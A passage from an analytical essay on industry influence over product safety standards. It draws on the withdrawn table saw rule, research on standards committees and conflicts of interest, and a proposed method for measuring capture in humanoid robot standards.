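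In February 2024 SawStop promised to open one key patent to everyone once a rule took effect. That would have helped, but the promise didn't cover its other patents, and the CPSC has no power to license patents. A voluntary standard might have protected competitors better. Under ANSI's patent policy, which applies to American National Standards such as UL's, the owner of a patent essential to a standard has to offer licenses on reasonable terms. The makers also gave up that protection when they voted the device down.

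### Twenty-two years without a rule

The CPSC began rulemaking eight years after the 2003 petition. It published a proposed rule in 2017 and a revised one in November 2023. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, called the analysis of the rule's effects on them deficient and asked for another.

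Feldman later became acting chairman and announced in August 2025 that the CPSC was dropping the proposal. According to the CPSC, he said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". (SawStop has belonged to a German company since 2017.) Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also recommended rolling back the proposed standards. The National Consumers League objected, citing 4,000 amputations a year.

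The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice, the CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to regulate blade injuries. Flesh detection therefore remains optional, and buyers who want it pay more.

The monopoly risk was a good reason to change the rule, for instance by tying it to licensing commitments or to the expiry of the main patents. It was a weaker reason to abandon the rule, because the injuries continue after the patents expire.

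### What carries over to robots

Balancing robots are also a new category that existing standards don't fit, and their makers are helping to write the replacement. The reason for a new category is better this time, because cutting the power to a humanoid can hurt someone, whereas the five-degree limit suited babies and the product simply failed it. Before exempting a new machine from an old requirement, a committee should ask whether meeting the requirement would cause harm or the machine just doesn't meet it. A humanoid standard that took its permitted stopping time from the leading model, without studying what happens to people nearby, would repeat the mistake of the 30-degree limit.

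Robot makers also hold most of the data on near misses and falls, as Fisher-Price held its reports of deaths. If a company sells humanoids to households, the CPSC will face the same secrecy rules and duty to rely on an adequate voluntary standard. A clause requiring a patented touch sensor or balance controller might improve safety but also give the patent holder control of the market.

The CPSC has no authority over products used in industrial settings, but OSHA can cite an employer for a recognized hazard without waiting for a product standard. A carmaker that buys 500 humanoids can also test them and demand changes, which the parents of a newborn can't do with a bed. Professional buyers aren't always careful, though. In a survey of 376 licensed childcare facilities published a year after the Rock 'n Play recall, one in ten of those that looked after babies were still using inclined sleepers.

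Robots can also record what happened in an accident. In one of the Rock 'n Play deaths, the parents said they had fastened the restraints, but Pilarz told investigators that the police thought the parents might not have. A data recorder like the one China proposes to require in humanoids could settle many such disputes. But injury data, like test hours, apply only to the software version running when they were collected.

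## Research on how membership shapes standards

Inclined sleepers and table saws became well known because babies died and people lost fingers. These two cases can't show how often a committee full of manufacturers writes a weak standard, because standards that work rarely lead to hearings. To find out, researchers have to study many standards, including ones that worked.

Existing studies measure different outcomes, which critics of industry drafting tend to conflate. A committee may take too long, publish a text so vague that every member already complies, write rules that are easy for established firms to meet but not for newcomers, or fail to prevent injuries that a better standard would have prevented. These problems need not occur together. A slow committee may produce an excellent standard, and a standard may keep newcomers out because it is strict.

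### Commercial conflict and delay

Delay is the easiest outcome to measure. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe studied it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on. The private sector supplied about half of the IETF's participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. For each working group, Simcoe calculated the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to companies, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

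A group with many companies might be slow only because its technology is complicated. To deal with this, Simcoe used a peculiarity of the IETF. Its working groups also publish documents that go through the same review as standards but get no official endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over these, so they show how long a group takes when nobody's product is at stake. In simplified form, the estimate is

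T = αS + βD + τ(D × S) + other factors,

where T is the number of days to reach consensus, D is the corporate share, and S is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document. The coefficient β picks up any slowness that accompanies corporate membership in both kinds of document. The extra slowness for standards, τ, is the estimated cost of commercial conflict.

Across 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, each additional percentage point of corporate participation added 7.8 days to the standard-setting process. The corporate share grew by about 30 points, which implies a delay of eight months for a typical standard. The average standard took 774 days. Drafts by academic and nonprofit authors took three to six months longer than others, and Simcoe suggests these authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

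Simcoe measured time rather than quality, and the theory behind the study allows for either better or worse standards. In the model, each member sponsors a technology and keeps improving it, and the committee adopts one when members no longer benefit from holding out. Firms with more to gain hold out longer, so the winning technology may be better. But if members settle by including a bit of everyone's design, the extra months may not improve the standard.

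These standards were meant to make products work together, so companies fought over whose technology would win. But if a lenient clause would save money for every robot maker on a safety committee, the makers have little to fight about and may agree quickly. Rapid agreement among makers could then be more worrying than a long dispute.

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that efforts to include more groups had also slowed work on AI standards, because newcomers couldn't attend consistently and reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. But Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's fast-track procedures risk corporate capture, because fewer people scrutinize the text. How long a standard took therefore doesn't reliably show whether industry controlled it.

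### Which firms get their way

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli wrote the best-known account of power at ISO, a book they summarize in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). ISO and the IEC, which together produce 85% of international product standards, are not required to keep many records. Büthe and Mattli therefore surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and conducted over 200 interviews, which also covered the private body that sets international accounting rules.

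In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that a country's influence depends less on its economic power than on how well its firms and other interested groups organize at home. Those groups need to hear about a project early and then agree on a common position. European institutions do this well for product standards and American ones for financial standards, so each side's interests tend to prevail in that area.

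Robotics may be an exception to Büthe and Mattli's view that the United States lacked early, organized involvement in product standards. A3 coordinates the American position, and employees of two American humanoid makers lead the drafting of the standard for balancing robots. Büthe and Mattli's findings also concern which firms and countries prevail over others. If a German robot-arm maker prevails over an American one, the person beside the robot may be no better or worse off.

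Some standards bodies publish enough data for outsiders to count participants. In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) counted those in the World Wide Web Consortium, using data from 2024. In the groups restricted to members, staff and invited experts, 20 of 397 organizations supplied half of all representatives. Google had the most, with 693 across all groups. Participation was much less concentrated in the groups open to everyone, and the researchers suspect that the membership fee explains the difference. Each organization has one vote, however many people it sends. Extra people can still argue a case more often and make it look widely supported, but Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that writing, editing and chairing may matter too.

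There seems to be no comparable study of robotics. The rosters and partial counts available for Chinese, Irish and European committees show who might have influence, but not how anyone used it.

Patents provide a more direct measure, because a company profits when a standard requires technology that it owns. *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations* (Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer, 2023) reviews this evidence and finds it mixed. In one study, a firm's involvement in the process was a better predictor than a patent's technical merit of whether the firm would declare the patent essential to a standard. Another found that the patents selected by four standards bodies had far more citations than average before they were selected, which suggests that committees were picking good technology. Large firms may often get their technology into standards because they lobby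 well or because they invent well, and much of the data fits both explanations.

Fiedler and colleagues build a theoretical model in which innovators own patents and implementers turn the technology into products. In the model, giving implementers more control lowers royalties, which at first increases sales and profits. Beyond a certain point, innovators stop contributing their best technology, so the standard gets worse and profits fall. This conclusion favors patent owners. Qualcomm, a large patent owner, funded the research center, though the authors say this did not affect their results.

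A robot committee might face a similar trade-off between sensor companies and robot builders. But in the model, consumers gain and lose along with the industry, and injuries are not considered. The model can therefore help decide how firms should share power among themselves, but it leaves out the conflict that matters most for safety, between the industry and the people its robots could injure.

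### What nobody has measured

Complaints about vague standards are common but rest mostly on argument. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that CEN and CENELEC may produce AI standards on bias that are too vague to guide anyone, because bias depends heavily on context and fundamental rights are hard to turn into technical steps. They add that the documents available so far avoid addressing the question directly. The chair of the European AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. Researchers could check whether such preferences affect the text by counting the "shall" clauses that have a usable test in standards from committees with different memberships.

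| Outcome | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Simcoe's estimate for internet standards | Whether slower standards are better |
| Vague or undemanding text | Mostly argument, such as that of Davis and Schmidt | Counts of binding, testable clauses by type of committee |
| Advantage for established firms | Studies of whose patents standards include | Effects of safety standards on newcomers |
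| Injuries | Counts for individual products, such as table saws | Injury rates under standards from different committees |

Medicine comes closest to a test of whether members' financial interests change what a committee writes, because researchers can compare experts who take money from drug companies with those who don't. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed such comparisons in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* and concluded that financial ties are associated with favorable recommendations. Their journal article, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, covers 21 studies. Favorable recommendations were 1.26 times as common where there were ties (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). If half of the documents without ties recommended a drug, about 63% of those with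 ties would.

That figure includes opinion pieces and review articles, which a single author can write. Clinical guidelines are more like standards because committees write them. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives an interval of 0.93 to 1.69 for guidelines alone, so the data are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn of confounding. A company may pay doctors who already believe in its drug, in which case the payment didn't cause their opinion.

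### Four steps from seats to injuries

The argument that industry has captured robot standards has four steps:

1. Firms hold most of the seats.
2. What those firms want differs from what would protect the public.
3. Their seats let them turn what they want into text.
4. The resulting text is weak enough that people get hurt.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each is 80% likely to be true given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 41% chance of being right.

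A majority of seats matters less if the firms holding them disagree, as companies at the IETF did for years. But rivals can share an interest, as table saw makers did in avoiding a rule that required SawStop's patented device. So it makes sense to ask, for each clause, whether any firm on the committee would gain from a stricter version. Such a firm has a reason to argue for the public's side even if it cares only about profit.

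Established firms may prefer strict rules. The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of capture was largely about companies using regulation to keep competitors out. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried instead that industry influence would lead to weak AI rules or none, though most didn't think capture had already happened. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in early 2024, mainly about American policy, and approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed, and in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) they see a growing threat to the rule of law.

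Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. In AI policy, people often disagree about the first condition, and the study's interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. The condition is easier to judge in robot safety, because hardly anyone disputes that a robot shouldn't crush people. But a strict standard can still fail the public. A humanoid standard could require expensive certification of every cable and connector but include no requirements for falls. It would burden newcomers and do little for bystanders, so the same standard could justify both the fears about strict rules and the fears about weak ones.

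Companies with seats on a standards committee can plausibly shape the text through drafting. Kris Shrishak, who took part in European AI standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less they have to change. This fits with interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which 15 of 17 interviewees named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than named any other channel.

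*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is some evidence of what companies contribute, and it bears on the usual argument that makers should shape standards because only they know how their products fail.

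The researchers' citation counts show that outsiders can bring evidence to a technical debate, but not that they could replace the makers. The counts miss data that no one else can cite, such as a company's log of robot falls, and the makers probably have a near monopoly on that kind of data.

Companies that have safety data may not share it, however. *Shiny Science* reports that David Michaels of George Washington University and colleagues accused the American chromium industry of knowingly withholding critical data from OSHA while the agency was deciding on a new exposure limit. Manufacturers had commissioned a study that found a significantly higher risk of lung cancer at exposures just above 1 microgram per cubic meter of air, when OSHA's limit was 52. If robot makers hold the only failure data, that is a strong reason to make them disclose it but a weaker reason to give them votes, since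 they could hand over the data without voting.

Influence is hard to trace even when the process is public. Tran and colleagues review research on American rulemaking, in which early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence and later studies with better data found that it did. A recent analysis of 854 federal rules complicates both findings, because in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency did not change the binding text. Agencies may discuss a powerful company's comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

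Large customers and lawsuits only partly make up for a weak safety standard. A large customer can demand stricter safety than the standard requires, but a family that buys one robot can't. A maker that meets a lenient standard can still lose a lawsuit, but it can cite its conformity in its defense, which can weaken the case against it. Lawsuits also come only after an injury, which a stricter standard could have prevented.

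### Why cause is hard to show

Even if industry-heavy committees did write weaker standards on average, their industry members might not be the cause. Companies send people to the committees where the stakes are high, and standards for new, dangerous machines may be weak because nobody yet knows how to test them.

Suppose there are 100 standards, 50 for machines that are hard to test and 50 for machines that are easy to test, each written by its own committee. Industry has a majority on 40 of the committees for hard-to-test machines and 10 of the committees for easy-to-test machines. Suppose also that membership has no effect on whether a standard is weak, and that 60% of the standards for hard-to-test machines and 20% of those for easy-to-test machines turn out weak.

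| Committees | Hard to test | Easy to test | Weak standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry majority | 40, of which 24 weak | 10, of which 2 weak | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| No industry majority | 10, of which 6 weak | 40, of which 8 weak | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Industry committees would seem almost twice as likely to write a weak standard, even though their members had no effect. The opposite error can occur if companies send extra people to fight an unusually strict draft. They may weaken the standard but still leave it stricter than average, which would make industry look harmless or even helpful.

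Confidential drafts make this worse, because outsiders can compare only the membership and the final text. *Vinyl Chloride* describes an American case in which that comparison suggests industry influence but does not establish it. At least seven of the 19 outside experts who reviewed a federal assessment of the chemical worked for or consulted for the chemical industry, and none represented unions or public interest groups. The final estimate of cancer risk from breathing it was about a tenth of the previous one. But the panel had accepted the environmental agency's own assertion that limits based on liver cancer would also protect against other cancers. A more balanced panel might have challenged that assertion or also deferred to the agency.

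Researchers most need a second committee with the same task but different members, and they don't have one. The IETF's unendorsed documents were a clever substitute in research on delay. ISO committees also publish Technical Reports, and researchers could compare how long those take with how long standards take. But Technical Reports contain no requirements, so researchers can't use them to learn how strict a standard's requirements would have been if other people had written them.

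### Coding drafts by who proposed each change

A better study would follow a standard's text from draft to draft. Research on baby formula shows that this is partly possible. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body that sets food standards, publishes its meeting reports. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) used these reports to examine the revision of a standard for follow-up formula between 2015 and 2019.

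Boatwright and colleagues counted an average of 68 national delegations each year, about 30 from high-income countries and fewer than five from the poorest. The delegations included more people from industry than from civil society, and some consisted entirely of industry delegates. The researchers also coded the arguments about labeling, protein levels and sugar. Industry argued from trade, science and the need for flexible standards, while civil society groups argued from public health, science and the benefits of breastfeeding. The next step would be to estimate how much each side changed the text.

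For a robot standard, researchers would need the successive drafts, the comments on them and the committee's responses. Coders who didn't know who had proposed a change would mark it as stricter, looser or neutral. Replacing "shall" with "should" or raising a force limit would count as looser. Other researchers would trace each proposal to the proposer's employer, even if it had reached the committee through a national body.

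It wouldn't be enough to compare how often the committee accepted proposals from makers and from everyone else, because makers may simply write better comments. The comparison has to allow for that, much as Simcoe's did. Suppose the committee accepts these shares of proposals:

| Proposed change | From makers | From others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Stricter | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

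Makers have a 5-point advantage when they ask for stricter text, which may reflect expertise. Their advantage is 10 points larger when they ask for looser text, and that difference would be the best evidence of capture. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, researchers would need roughly 725 proposals in each of the four groups, or 2,900 in total. The Chinese driver-assistance draft attracted 1,764 comments in one round, so two or three standards of that size might be enough if the proposals were evenly divided among the groups. They probably wouldn't be, and 50 similar comments from one company shouldn't count as 50 independent cases, so a real study would need more.

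Makers might also propose looser text mainly where the draft is unreasonable. To account for this, independent engineers could grade the quality of each proposal without knowing who made it, and the analysis could then compare proposals with similar grades.

A company's influence on the first draft is harder to detect, because a company that wrote the original clause has no need to propose a change. Researchers could compare the first draft with members' internal policies and product specifications. A match like the one between the 30-degree limit and the Rock 'n Play would suggest, though not prove, that the requirement was based on an existing product.

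Most of the documents for such a study already exist, since ISO committees have to respond to every comment on a committee draft. The main obstacle is access. The IETF keeps its drafts and mailing lists in public archives, while CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to leave the participating organizations. ISO and the European bodies could release their working documents a few years after publishing a standard, with trade secrets removed, when candid remarks would embarrass fewer people. Researchers could then learn whether makers had weakened the text. They would need longer to establish whether any weakening led to injuries, because they would also need injury records for robots built to different standards.
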